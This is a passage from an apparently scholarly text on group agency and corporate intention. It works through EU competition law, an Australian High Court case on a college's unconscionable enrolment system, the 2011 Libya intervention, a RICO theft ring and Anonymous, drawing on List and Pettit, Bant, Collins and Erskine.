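### Control without attitudes

The verdicts of the register, the functional criterion and EU competition law often differ:

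| Arrangement | Legal persons | Group agents | Undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon and his boot company | Two | None, if he alone decided | One |
| Parent with thirty one-ship companies | Thirty-one | One | One |
| Parent with a brewery, opticians and buses | Four | Up to four | Parent presumed to form a unit with each subsidiary it fully owns |
| Northwall and Southwall | Two | One or two, depending on how the siblings plan | Not one merely because the same family owns both |

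Undertakings match group agents better than companies do, but the tests for the two are different. The Court asks who controls conduct on a market, while List and Pettit ask whether a collective has beliefs and goals that fit together and guide what it does. A parent that ordered one subsidiary to raise its prices and another to undercut them would exercise decisive influence over both, however confused its strategy. If it contradicted itself all the time, List and Pettit would have reason to doubt that there was an agent. Salomon's case also shows the difference, because one man's control of everything is enough to make an undertaking, but one man is hardly a group.

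Cartels show most clearly how the functional test of agency differs from competition law's test for a single undertaking. A well-run cartel may have a secretariat, sales quotas, regular meetings and penalties for members who cheat. It gathers information about the market, aims at a price, and adjusts the quotas when demand falls. On a functional criterion, it could well be a group agent with companies as its members. Competition law must still treat those companies as separate undertakings, because it forbids agreements between them. If judges used List and Pettit's criterion, the best-organised cartels would have the strongest claim to be single undertakings and so to escape the prohibition.

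Under *Sumal*, the boundaries of the undertaking also vary with the market under investigation, whereas an agent's attitudes are supposed to fit together across everything it does. The Commission can impose a fine only for an infringement that the undertaking committed intentionally or negligently, so EU law does take account of attitudes here. But the requirement is easy to meet, because it is enough that somebody with authority to act for the undertaking took part in the cartel, even if its senior managers knew nothing about it. Judges who need to know what a company itself believed or intended have to look for other evidence.

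## A college before the High Court of Australia: finding out what a company intended

Captain Cook College sold online diplomas. In late 2015 it enrolled thousands of people who never logged on, and each of them ended up in debt to the government. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), seven judges of the High Court of Australia had to decide whether Productivity Partners, the company that ran the college, had acted unconscionably. The college argued that it had never intended its sales agents to mislead anyone. In response, two of the judges explained at length what it takes for a company to intend something.

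### What the college did

Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid a student's fees straight to the college. The student owed the government the fees plus 20 per cent, and repaid this debt through the tax system once she earned enough. She owed nothing if she withdrew by the *census date*, which the college set two weeks into each unit. A full course cost between $13,000 and $20,000, and the college kept the money even if she never opened a lesson.

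More than nine in ten enrolments came through sales agents, who earned a 20 per cent commission when students passed their census dates. The commission gave sales agents an obvious reason to mislead people about the debt or fill in their forms for them, and the college's own registers recorded many complaints that they had done so.

The college had two safeguards. About two days after an application, staff phoned the applicant, without the agent present, to check that she understood the debt and could cope with the course. Staff also withdrew students who were not taking part and could not be reached. According to a later Federal Court of Australia judgment, from 2025, they could also withdraw students they judged unsuitable. In May 2015 the college's figures showed that about half of its online recruits were leaving before the first census date, largely because of these withdrawals. Managers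 also knew what happened without withdrawals. A partner called Sero ran an online campus for the college and withdrew nobody, and an audit in late 2014 found that about 85 per cent of its students had passed the census date without ever logging on.

Enrolments fell during 2015. Agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult" and sent recruits elsewhere. On 7 September the college dropped both safeguards. Agents could now ring the college themselves with the applicant beside them, and staff stopped withdrawing students who had vanished.

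| | 1 November 2014 to 6 September 2015 | 7 September to 18 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of these with no log-in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of these with no unit of competency completed | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the consumer regulator, sued the college under a statute that forbids unconscionable conduct in trade. The statute covers "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour", even if nobody identifies a particular victim. The regulator also alleged that Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, Site, was knowingly concerned in the conduct, and that Site was too, through him. The regulator won at trial and, on almost every point, in the first appeal.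 In August 2024 all seven High Court judges dismissed the further appeals.

### Looking for a guilty person

Most serious wrongs require a guilty state of mind, and the legal scholar Elise Bant points out that the law is generally designed for human beings. Judges traditionally dealt with companies by finding a senior person who had the required state of mind and treating that state of mind as the company's. Lawyers call this the *identification doctrine* and the senior person the company's *directing mind and will*. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at the advertised price and its manager failed to notice. The House of Lords held that he was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's, so Tesco escaped conviction.

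Judges have since relaxed the doctrine. In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council held that the purpose of a statute can determine whose knowledge counts as the company's, so a company could know what its investment manager knew even if its board did not. Australian statutes go further and let the state of mind of an ordinary employee or agent count. But these statutes still require that a single person had that state of mind, as Bant (2025) notes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*.

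There may be no such person. Suppose the college's admissions staff had known that agents were deceiving applicants, its accountants had known how much the withdrawals cost, and its directors had approved a "simpler" process without knowing either. Nobody would have intended to profit from students who didn't understand what they had signed. Combining what everybody knew doesn't solve the problem, because facts known to different people don't amount to an intention. The doctrine also gives directors a reason not to ask questions. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong similarly complains that English law still focuses on whose knowledge counts, when the harm often comes from procedures and fragmented structures.

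The real college was an easier case. Wills had heard about the Sero audit, and he chaired the meeting at which managers came to expect that the changes would go ahead. The chief executive admitted shortly before the trial that he had been knowingly involved. The courts held Site liable in the old way, by attributing Wills's knowledge and conduct to it, and they could probably have attributed the chief executive's state of mind to the college. The case therefore illustrates the new method but does not show that judges needed it.

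### Reading the intention from the system

Bant calls her alternative *systems intentionality*. On this model, companies manifest their states of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices that they actually run. She means that a system is evidence of what the company intends and also embodies that intention, so no individual needs to have the intention as well. If a firm's website adds insurance to every order unless the customer objects, the firm presumably intends to sell insurance that way, even if the programmer has left and no current manager knows about the setting.

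The model is based on the systems a company actually uses, so a handbook that everybody ignores matters little. This avoids the trouble French had with companies that break their own official policies.

In the High Court of Australia, Justice Gordon adopted the model, citing Bant. "Corporations 'think' and act through systems", she wrote, and systems connect a series of steps to an end. Some systems also have knowledge built into them. For example, a predatory business model makes money only if there are vulnerable customers to exploit. Gordon concluded that, to raise its revenue, the college had removed controls it knew protected students, and that a court could infer from this design what the college intended.

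Justice Edelman reached a similar view in separate reasons. He called the concept "systems liability", noted that others call it group agency, and cited List and Pettit's book. He compared a company to a team in Australian football, which can score a point when an opponent puts the ball through the posts, even though none of its own players kicked it. Group-agent realists can welcome his method, but he did not endorse realism. He called a company a "construct" and talk of its doing things a "heuristic".

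### How far the judges went

Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot rejected the college's argument on a simpler ground. The statute lets a court consider any circumstances that were reasonably foreseeable, so the regulator did not have to prove that the college intended any misconduct. Justices Gleeson and Beech-Jones agreed with their reasons on this point. These four judges were a majority of the seven, so the result did not depend on systems intentionality. Justice Gleeson even described the regulator's case as one about what the college's "directing mind or minds" knew or ought to have known.

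It is harder to tell how far the other judges support the model. Justice Steward agreed with Gordon's reasons for finding the conduct unconscionable, but spent most of his judgment arguing that unconscionable conduct must involve serious moral wrong. Beech-Jones agreed with Gordon about the meaning of the statute. The paragraphs he cited include her remark that companies think through systems, but not the later passage where she infers what the college intended. Cheong counts both men as supporters of Gordon's reasoning. Bant says only that this is arguable, and describes the endorsement as "partial and constrained". Bant's caution seems justified, since Beech-Jones could accept Gordon's reading of this statute without accepting a general theory of corporate minds.

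Even so, Gageler and Jagot wrote that the college "intended to regain its market share" without asking which manager had that intention. Judges evidently find it natural to ascribe some goals directly to a company, and the dispute is about the goals that would make it culpable.

Scholars have since tried to extend the idea. Cheong argues that English judges already reason this way when they decide whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people its subsidiary has harmed. Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, asks what the model implies for public bodies, which increasingly automate their core work, leaving fewer officials whose purposes a court could examine. She also applies the model to corporate groups. If a parent's office runs thirty companies with one ship each as a single fleet, a judge could infer the parent's intentions from how the fleet operates. She still treats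 the companies as separate legal persons and holds the parent responsible for its own conduct in coordinating them.

### Beside List and Pettit's test

The evidence Gordon would use overlaps a great deal with the evidence that theorists of group agency use. She would look inside a company at staff testimony, scripts, pay and promotion criteria, audit results and the default settings of its software. She would also look outside it, at patterns of harm, the incentives it offers customers, and what customers experience. Functionalists about group agency emphasise the internal evidence, and interpretivists the external. A court can use both, because the statute's "system of conduct" refers to an internal method of working and its "pattern of behaviour" to what an observer sees repeated.

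The college's records are also evidence of situational robustness, because they show how it behaved as circumstances changed. It kept the safeguards while recruits were plentiful, but when agents began to take their recruits elsewhere, it found out why and removed the safeguards that were putting them off. List and Pettit would expect an agent with a goal to behave this way, and the behaviour supports ascribing the goal of revenue to the college better than the sales figures alone.

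However, List and Pettit ask whether a collective is an agent at all, which depends on whether its attitudes fit together, while Bant starts with a company that the law already recognises and asks what it intended on some occasion. The consultant who is her company's only director and employee could set its software to overcharge clients, and a judge using Bant's method could find that the company intended this, even though there is no group. A large company might discipline its agents for lying and also pay them bonuses that make lying profitable. A court could infer an intention from the bonuses alone. List and Pettit would want to know what the company does when the two policies conflict, and would begin to doubt that it was an agent if it never resolved such conflicts.

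Neither method requires a company to have attitudes that its members reject. Edelman says that a company can have an intention that no individual holds, which makes the method useful when responsibility is spread out, but the method can also be used when an individual does hold the intention. Beech-Jones attributed knowledge and intention to the college while finding that Wills shared them.

Spokespersons matter much less to Bant than to Pettit, who treats conversability as the evidence that establishes a group's agency. Two weeks after the changes, the chief executive emailed Wills and others that the college had a "very robust and rigorous" process for choosing and monitoring agents. The college's contracts also required agents to deal fairly. The first appeal court found that such measures were not enough to protect students, and that there was no evidence any officer believed they worked.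 Pettit would discount these assurances too, because the members did not live up to them. But on Bant's model, a company that never announced a policy could still have intentions if it had working routines.

### Effects that nobody adopted as aims

A system can have effects that nobody wanted. A supermarket that replaces its cashiers with self-service tills may lose more stock to thieves, and its managers may know this from other branches, but they don't intend the thefts. If judges could infer an intention from every foreseeable result of a system, they would have to find that a building firm intends the accidents on its sites.

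Gordon's reasoning is open to this objection because she concludes from the "inevitable consequence" of the changes that the college meant to produce it. Edelman has a better reply, which is that foresight, even of something certain, is only evidence of intention. Intention, he says, covers the ends a person chooses and the means chosen to reach them. Someone who flies from London to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

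We can apply this distinction by asking whether the plan would still have worked without the effect. The supermarket saves on wages even if nobody steals, but the college's plan depended on keeping students whom it could not reach. When the college stopped withdrawing those students, they stayed enrolled past the census date, which raised its revenue and pleased the agents, who then received their commission. The college may have regretted that the students learned nothing, but keeping them was its means of making money.

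It is less clear that the college intended its agents' misconduct. Edelman says it did, again as a means. He could point out that the phone call cost the college money whenever it caught someone an agent had misled. But the call also slowed willing applicants, and the college would have earned just as much if its agents had found thousands of keen students. Gageler and Jagot call the distinction between intending misconduct and intending to earn more in spite of it "real". They seem right, although the college could be condemned for taking advantage of the misconduct either way.

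A company's conduct after it learns of an effect is further evidence of what it intended. The trial judge said that the case would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how. By February 2016, Wills knew that as many as 55 per cent of the students past their first census date were out of contact and had not engaged with the college. The college kept claiming fees for students from the disputed intake until September. Its persistence makes an innocent mistake hard to believe, but doesn't prove intention, since the supermarket keeps its tills too.

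Gordon and Edelman also differ about systems that nobody designed. Gordon allows that a system may "develop organically as a practice", while Edelman requires it to be built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Suppose call-centre staff on commission discover that they sell more when they skip the warning about fees. New recruits copy them, and the directors, who see only the sales figures, raise the commission. On Gordon's account, skipping the warning may already be part of how the company acts. Edelman would ask whether the directors' authority extends to the practice or only to the commission. A judge who followed him would therefore still have to investigate individuals, but would not have to find one who wanted customers misled.

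## The Libya intervention of 2011: from a coalition of states to an alliance command

A group of states that goes to war together isn't registered the way a company is, so people who want to praise or blame the group must first work out whether it is an agent. The 2011 intervention in Libya is a useful case because many of the same states fought under two arrangements. For the first twelve days they acted as a loose coalition led by the United States. Then NATO, which had 28 members at the time, took command.

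### Twelve days in March

On 17 March 2011, the United Nations Security Council authorised member states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking his opponents. Two days later, several states began military action. According to NATO (2012), the United States led this operation, Odyssey Dawn, and NATO did not command it.

NATO took over one task at a time. Its ships began enforcing an arms embargo on 23 March, and the next day it agreed to enforce a no-fly zone. On the morning of 31 March it took sole command of the operation, including strikes on forces that threatened civilians. So for about a week, NATO ran the embargo at sea while the coalition was still bombing targets on land.

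The handover to NATO changed who gave the orders. The political theorist Toni Erskine explains in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014) that one state usually directs the fighting in a coalition of the willing, but the others don't wholly give up their own chains of command or rules about when to open fire. From 31 March the North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, set the aims of the operation. NATO's military headquarters in Belgium carried out the Council's decisions through a command in Naples under a Canadian general, Charles Bouchard. An air operations centre in northern Italy ran the air campaign.

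Each government still decided what to contribute. At NATO's press briefing that day, Bouchard said the transfer of units to his command was a national decision. Giampaolo di Paola, the admiral who chaired NATO's Military Committee, said all 28 governments had agreed to the operation and about 20 were sending ships or aircraft. AFP reported in *NATO finally takes full command of Libya campaign* (2011) that only a minority would do any bombing. When a reporter from the German Press Agency remarked that the Germans weren't there, NATO's spokesperson answered that German officers were serving in the chain of command.

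The handover also affected who would answer for mistakes. The Bishop of Tripoli had said that air raids killed 40 people in the city before NATO took over. Bouchard replied that NATO's command had begun only that morning, though he promised to find out whether any NATO forces had been involved. Anyone who wanted to blame the coalition for those deaths, and not just the state whose aircraft dropped the bombs, had to show that the coalition could bear blame.

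### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

The philosopher Stephanie Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, sorts all groups of agents into three kinds:

- A *collective* consists of agents united under a group-level procedure for making decisions. They operate it rationally, and it can take account of moral considerations.
- A *coalition* has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to respond to one another in pursuing it.
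- A *combination* is any other collection of agents, such as the people in a pub.

Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree where to have lunch are a collective. The sunbathers around them, who arrived separately and spaced out their towels, may be a coalition. Members of a coalition must have exactly the same goal. Two tennis players share the goal of playing, but not the goal of winning, because each wants a different player to win. Similarly, states are a coalition if they all want to promote democracy, but not if each merely wants to be democratic itself.

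On this account, a collective is an agent only if it meets three conditions. First, its members must be committed to going along with the results of the group's decision procedure unless something important overrides that commitment. Second, the procedure must draw on what the members say and do, but reach decisions in a different way from any member deciding alone. Third, when members carry out a decision, their actions must count as the group's.

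The "member states" that the Security Council authorised on 17 March were a combination, which included Libya. The states that attacked two days later openly shared the goal of protecting civilians and coordinated their operations, so they were at least a coalition. Whether they were more than that depends on how they settled disagreements. They remained a coalition if each chose its own targets and only kept the others informed, but Collins would call them a collective if they had undertaken to abide by their joint decisions. NATO is an easier case, and Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, lists it among the clearest examples of intergovernmental organisations that are agents.

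### General Texas

Erskine denies that coalitions of the willing can be agents, and she names the first phase in Libya as one of these coalitions. She thinks an organisation is a moral agent if it has five features:

- an identity that goes beyond those of its members
- a decision-making structure that can commit it to a policy some or all of its members don't hold
- ways of turning its decisions into actions
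- an identity over time
- a conception of itself as a unit.

A coalition of the willing has a conception of itself, because its members chose to join. Its main failing is how it makes decisions. The members bargain to reach a consensus but can't bind a state that disagrees, so the coalition has no policy apart from its members' policies and no way of acting on one. It also doesn't exist before the crisis, so it can't have had a duty to respond.

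Collins answered in *Are "Coalitions of the Willing" Moral Agents?* (2014). She imagines that the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey intervene in Syria and need to agree on a commander. Each state's first choice is its own general and its second is General Texas, so they compromise on Texas, whose careless orders get many people killed. Each state can truthfully say that it would have chosen somebody else. Collins concludes that the coalition made the decision and is to blame for it.

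She also asks what makes a procedure formal enough for Erskine. If a formal procedure must always give the same result from the same starting opinions, then states would fail the test too, because nobody can predict the wording of a law just from what each legislator wants it to say. This is a good objection, since Erskine counts most states as agents.

The story about General Texas is less convincing. Two people haggling over a used car may settle on a price that neither wanted, but they are not a group agent. The three states' separate preferences explain the appointment, much as the drivers' own aims explained the traffic. We would learn more from what happened next. The case for an agent is much stronger if the states have a settled way of dealing with problems, such as Turkey disliking one of Texas's orders or Texas falling ill, and if Turkey would normally go along with the result.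 Collins does say that members of these coalitions are "fairly robustly committed" to what they agree. Where that is true, the commitment is better evidence of agency than the compromise.

### Duties to organise

Erskine thinks states can still be responsible when their coalition isn't an agent. She adapts a case from the philosopher Virginia Held, in which three strangers see a building collapse on a man, leaving him trapped and bleeding. Moving the beams takes all three of them, but they can't agree how to start, and he dies while they argue. Held blames each of them for failing to adopt a way of deciding.

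Erskine doubts this verdict about the strangers in the street. If any plan would have saved the man, each stranger should have gone along with somebody else's. If the choice of plan was difficult, they hardly had time to organise. She thinks the verdict suits states better, because a badly chosen intervention can make matters worse and governments often have some warning of a massacre. She therefore argues that, if the cause in Libya was just and no state could have acted effectively alone, states would have had a duty to form a coalition even without a UN resolution. Sharing the work does not reduce any state's responsibility, because each can achieve more with others than alone, so we should expect more of it. States also have a continuing duty to build permanent organisations that respond better than a hasty coalition can.

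Collins reaches a similar view with a different argument. In *Precis of Group Duties*, she argues that only something that can make decisions can have duties, which excludes coalitions and combinations. Their members can still have *coordination duties*, which require them to act in response to one another and sometimes to form a collective. The duty to form a collective must belong to the members, because a group that isn't yet an agent can't do anything, including turn itself into one.

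Anne Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that this threefold scheme clarifies less than it seems to. She was out riding with two friends when one of them, Jane, had a bad fall. She would work out what she and the other friend should do by starting with what they could know about the situation and each other, rather than with what kind of group they were. Collins answers that we can't ask what the agents know until we know which agents there are. The kind of group also affects what its members should do. Riders who already settle things by talking should talk, while members of a coalition should each do their part of the best plan, presuming that the others will do theirs.

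Collins accepts that some groups are borderline and that others, such as protest movements, change from one kind to another. Her division probably matters more to someone who later wants an apology than to a government deciding on 18 March whether to send aircraft. That government mainly needs to know what other governments will do.

Gunnar Björnsson finds it odd to say that strangers on a beach can rescue a swimmer through their separate decisions but cannot decide to rescue her. Collins replies that producing an outcome doesn't require deciding on it, since even the weather can produce one. In her view, a decision has to guide what the decider does next and fit with its other attitudes, and a crowd of strangers has no attitudes for it to fit with. Her position is close to List and Pettit's, although she is more permissive about procedures.

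### Consensus, exit and members that are agents themselves

The North Atlantic Treaty contains few rules about how the allies should make decisions. They developed the requirement that everyone agree through practice, as the Swedish defence research agency FOI (2024) points out. An observer who read only the treaty would therefore miss NATO's most important procedure. According to NATO, there is no voting, and governments consult until they reach a decision they can all accept.

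A group with this rule can still have a view of its own, because members can accept a decision without favouring it. *To Protect the Pledge* explains that under NATO's *silence procedure*, a proposal passes unless some government objects before a deadline, so an ally can acquiesce without voting yes. In the 1980s NATO sometimes let a couple of dissenters record their reservations in footnotes, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Collins imagines friends who agree on pizza though none wants it, because each wrongly thinks the others do.

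Consensus avoids the discursive dilemma, but it can leave NATO with no view at all, as a unanimity rule would leave the tenure committee. In February 2003 the United States asked NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey in case of war with Iraq. France, Germany and Belgium formally objected before the deadline (Congressional Research Service 2003). The allies got round the deadlock by moving the question to a committee on which France had no seat.

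A gap of this kind need not count against NATO's agency, since people have no opinion on many questions. It would count if NATO had no position whenever circumstances changed. How often that happens depends partly on the default when governments cannot agree. NATO at first authorised the Libya operation for up to 90 days. One government can end an operation that lapses unless every government renews it, or prolong one that continues until every government agrees to stop. Under either rule, Bouchard could order flights without asking all 28 governments each time, because the Council had delegated command to him. This gave NATO a flexibility in daily operations that the Council itself lacked.

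Members can also withdraw. Bill Wringe objects that, on Collins's account, a member that stops being committed to the group's procedure is no longer a member, and so can escape the duties of membership by refusing them. Collins replies that it may still have ordinary duties, including a duty to rejoin. The freedom to leave does not by itself rule out agency, since companies survive resignations. But a state that leaves also removes its aircraft from the campaign. If a small contributor had withdrawn, Bouchard could probably have given its missions to others. The United States supplied what di Paola called "unique capabilities", and the campaign might well have collapsed without them. NATO therefore had some internal robustness, but how much depended on which member left.

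NATO's members are themselves group agents, but this is less of a problem. List and Pettit's definition doesn't restrict what an agent's parts may be, and Collins describes agents nested several levels deep, with the State Department inside the United States and the United States inside the Security Council. Nesting makes commitments less certain, because a state's own procedures may prevent it from keeping a promise. On the day of the handover, NATO welcomed a contribution from Sweden, a partner country, that the Swedish parliament had not yet debated.

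Nesting also means that one air strike can be the act of a pilot, a state and an alliance. Erskine holds that agents at all these levels can be responsible at once. But sometimes only the state is acting. When a reporter asked di Paola about British and American intelligence officers said to be in Libya, he said that NATO had no forces on the ground and treated the officers' presence as a matter for the two governments.

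### An agent on some subjects

Erskine thinks that groups can meet her criteria to varying degrees. Collins insists that collectives differ in kind from coalitions because the two don't lie on a single scale, though she accepts that some groups are borderline. NATO's conduct in Libya suggests that we should also ask on which matters a group is an agent.

Di Paola told reporters that the allies had a single interpretation of the UN resolution, since without one NATO's Council could not have made a decision. He also knew that NATO would stop any ship that tried to carry weapons to either side, even an ally's. But the Council had not discussed sending a force to stabilise the country after the war, and NATO left political contact with the rebels' council in Benghazi to individual governments. NATO therefore had settled attitudes about the embargo but none about who should govern Libya. Similarly,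 Collins says of intergovernmental organisations in general that their members together fix the range of questions an organisation may decide, but that within that range it has more power than any one of them.

A group can be an agent even if its range of subjects is narrow, just as Pettit's robot can. Within that range, its agency can be more or less robust. One group may cope with a dozen changes of circumstance before its members have to negotiate from scratch, while another may cope with only two.

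Subjects are not always easy to separate, though. Reporters at the briefing asked what would happen if an ally armed the rebels. Di Paola at first called the question hypothetical and said it wasn't for him to judge what nations did on their own. When another reporter raised it again, he said NATO would stop a ship carrying the weapons. If NATO had kept up its blockade while knowingly letting its own members deliver weapons, it would have defeated its own aim, and we would have had reason to doubt that it was an agent even on the embargo.

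A coalition government has similar limits. Britain's in 2011 was made up of the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. Under the convention of collective responsibility, ministers may argue in private but must defend the cabinet's decisions in public or resign. Collins gives this convention as the clearest example of how a state turns disagreement into a single position, and it also provides the one voice that Pettit looks for. The cabinet is therefore a collective in Collins's sense, despite the name "coalition". But the two parties kept their own leaders, members and policies, and each hoped to beat the other at the next election, where, like the tennis players, they didn't even share a goal.

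In May 2011, while British aircraft were flying over Libya under NATO command, Britain's two governing parties campaigned on opposite sides of a referendum on how to elect members of parliament. A minister from either party could have stated the government's policy on Libya, but a minister's answer on the voting system depended on which party they belonged to.

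## A theft ring, Anonymous and a token-voting organisation: networks without a charter

NATO had a treaty and the British cabinet had its conventions, but many networks have neither, and people may have to argue in court about whether they are groups at all. To find out whether such a network is an agent, we can ask how it makes decisions, whether anyone can speak for it, and whether its members act on its decisions. The last two questions come from Pettit's idea of conversability. The first matters because a spokesperson has nothing to report if the group can't settle its disagreements.

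### Breaking into night-deposit boxes

In the 1990s a ring of thieves stole from banks in New York, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin, mostly by breaking into the boxes where shops leave their takings at night. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United States* (2009) describes a core group that recruited other people from time to time. Before each theft the participants met, collected tools such as crowbars, fishing gaffs and walkie-talkies, and agreed who would drive and who would keep watch. Afterwards they generally split the money. They seem to have had no leader and no long-term plan. The core group committed more than 30 thefts between 1991 and 1994. Edmund Boyle had joined by 1994 and took part in many more attempts over the next five years.

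Prosecutors charged Boyle under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which makes it a crime to take part in running an "enterprise" through a pattern of certain other crimes. An enterprise can be a company or a group of people "associated in fact although not a legal entity". Boyle wanted the judge to tell the jury that the ring had to have a hierarchy distinct from the thefts. The judge refused, and told the jury that what such a group does is often better proof of its existence than an abstract analysis of its structure. The jury convicted Boyle on 11 of 12 counts, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by seven votes to two.

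The Court agreed with Boyle that an association-in-fact needs a structure, but it required only a purpose, relationships among the people in the group, and enough longevity for them to pursue the purpose. The group needs no chain of command, fixed roles, name, regular meetings or rules. Its members can decide things as they come up, "by majority vote, consensus, a show of strength, etc.", and can do nothing for months between crimes. Several officials who each take many bribes are still not an enterprise if they act without coordinating.

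This is a functional criterion, but it requires much less than List and Pettit do. A ring could meet it even if its members quarrelled over every job and the strongest man always won. The test does not require each decision to fit with the last, or members to go along with decisions they dislike. The Court is stricter only on longevity, since Pettit sets no minimum lifespan.

The actual ring was better organised than the bathers who formed a human chain. It had a routine for planning, and it could vary its methods, sometimes trying bank vaults and robberies as well. We would most like to know what happened when the thieves disagreed, which the jury didn't have to find out. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, described whoever was available turning up when somebody had a lead on a box. The case for an agent is much stronger if a man who thought a job too risky usually came anyway because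 the others had decided on it. If he stayed at home that night, the thieves' separate wishes explain each theft well enough. The ring also didn't need anyone to speak for it, since it asked nobody outside for credit or trust. Pettit might accept the thieves' talk among themselves as evidence, although a lookout who radios a driver isn't speaking for the ring.

Stevens thought that Congress meant RICO to cover only "business-like" groups with an existence apart from their crimes. He would have looked for evidence such as a framework for making decisions, internal discipline, regular meetings, or a practice of reinvesting the proceeds. On a broader reading, he argued, RICO would absurdly forbid people to conduct a pattern of crimes through a pattern of crimes, and would hardly differ from the law against conspiracy. The majority replied that a conspiracy can be complete once people have agreed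 and one of them has taken one step, whereas RICO requires a continuing group and a series of actual crimes.

His list is closer than the majority's to List and Pettit's test, but his reason for it is different. Under their test, a gang that did nothing except rob banks could be an agent if it was well enough organised, like Pettit's robot with its single goal. It would not have to deserve respect or have a legitimate sideline, because its agency would depend on how it made decisions.

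The majority could set a low standard for an enterprise because Boyle was on trial and faced prison, rather than the ring itself. RICO even allows a single individual to be an enterprise. A prosecutor therefore has to show that there was an enterprise for the defendant to take part in, but not that it had beliefs or goals of its own.

### Who lifted the piano?

The Supreme Court required relationships among the thieves but said little about what kind. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, bases a group's agency on the ties within it. He observes that a gang can be responsible for something when none of its members is individually responsible, which makes it hard to say exactly which group is responsible. Most earlier logics of action give one of two extreme answers. In some, whatever a group brings about, every larger group that contains it also brings about, so if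 the ring robbed a bank, the ring and an uninvolved stranger robbed it together. In others, no larger group ever counts as bringing about what the smaller group did.

Troquard's alternative is the *cohesion network*, a diagram of who helps whom. Its points are parts of the group, either single members or several members together, and an arrow from one part to another means that the first helps the second. Every member has to be at one end of some arrow. The whole group cannot be a point, because Troquard wants to explain what the whole does by what its parts do.

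He defines help precisely. Person *i* successfully assists person *j* to achieve a result φ if *j* tries to achieve φ, and *i* brings it about that φ happens if *j* tries. In symbols, where E means "brings it about that" and A means "tries to bring it about that", this is:

Eᵢ(Aⱼφ → φ) ∧ Aⱼφ

Therefore, φ does happen. A group brings φ about if at least one of its permitted networks consists entirely of successful assistance towards φ.

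Suppose a lookout and a thief are after the money in a box, and let φ be that the money leaves the box. A pair can have only three networks: the lookout helps the thief, the thief helps the lookout, or each helps the other. If the lookout makes sure the thief succeeds by warning him whenever a patrol car comes near, the first network holds and the two have stolen the money together. Now suppose the lookout falls asleep and no patrol car comes. The lookout has brought nothing about, so he hasn't helped the thief. The thief can't have helped him either, because a sleeping man isn't trying to steal anything. No network holds, so the thief, and not the pair, has stolen the money.

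Three people lifting a piano need a different network, in which each helps the other two. They lift it together if all three try and each ensures that the piano will go up if the other two try. If two are strong enough to manage alone and the third only rests his hands on the lid, he does not affect whether they succeed. In that case the three have not lifted the piano together, though the two may have.

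The logic can also show where a failure lies. In Charles Schulz's *Peanuts* cartoons, Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick and usually snatches it away at the last moment. He clearly tries, so her half of the assistance is missing. But her failure isn't always malicious. In one 1952 strip, she holds the ball so tightly that he can't kick it.

Much depends on which networks are permitted, and Troquard leaves that choice to whoever applies the logic. His groups also need far less than List and Pettit's. They don't have to share an intention, be aware of their goal or have any way of making decisions. The bathers would probably qualify, since each link in the chain helps the rest to reach the swimmer. The logic also lets us translate any statement about what a group brings about into one about what individuals bring about and try to do. Troquard uses this translation to prove that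 a computer can always determine whether a statement is a theorem, but it also means that an eliminativist could accept the whole system.

So Troquard gives us a way to work out who committed a particular burglary, which is different from finding out whether the ring was an agent. A court may find the first more useful. Different people turned up on different nights, and Boyle had nothing to do with the thefts before he joined. We can say who carried out each theft without deciding whether it was the same ring throughout.

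### A name that anybody can use

People who post on the message board 4chan without giving a name appear there as "Anonymous". In 2008 some of them used the label for a campaign against the Church of Scientology, and over the next few years people in many countries used it for street protests, leaks and attacks on websites. Anonymous had no list of members, and anyone could join by acting in its name.

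The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman spent years in Anonymous's chat rooms and wrote about them in *Hacker, Hoaxer, Whistleblower, Spy* (2014). Somebody would propose a target, and an operation went ahead if enough other people took it up. But some participants had much more influence than others. During Operation Payback in 2010, a small circle that included people who ran the chat servers discussed strategy in a private channel, while a much larger crowd followed events in public ones. The crowd used a free program to flood websites with traffic, and one of its settings let the organisers choose the target for a volunteer's computer. In December, participants attacked PayPal, which had stopped handling donations to the publisher WikiLeaks. The following year, American prosecutors said a group calling itself Anonymous had coordinated the attack, but they charged fourteen people and not the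 group.

During an operation like this, the participants had a shared target and some means of choosing the next one, so they were at least a coalition in Collins's sense. But joining the attack on PayPal didn't commit anyone to joining anything else. People who disliked a plan could ignore it or start their own operation under the same name, without having to argue against the plan or resign.

Anonymous also had no single voice. In February 2011 an open letter from "Anonymous" threatened the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation that pickets funerals. A second statement, also from "Anonymous", denied that the group had sent the letter. Some days later a hacker defaced one of the church's web pages during a live interview with its spokeswoman. A company could call such a letter a forgery, because only certain people may write on its behalf. Nobody could forge a letter from Anonymous,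 so the denial did not settle whether the group had threatened the church. Whoever wrote the letter had as much right to the name as whoever wrote the denial. Neither was a spokesperson in Pettit's sense, because nobody had undertaken to act on what either wrote.

Anonymous therefore illustrates why conversability has to mean more than producing speech that others can understand. It published many clear statements, and an observer could even use them to predict, for instance, that people using the name would probably be angry about censorship. But, as with Generation X, that is only a claim about what most of the participants thought.

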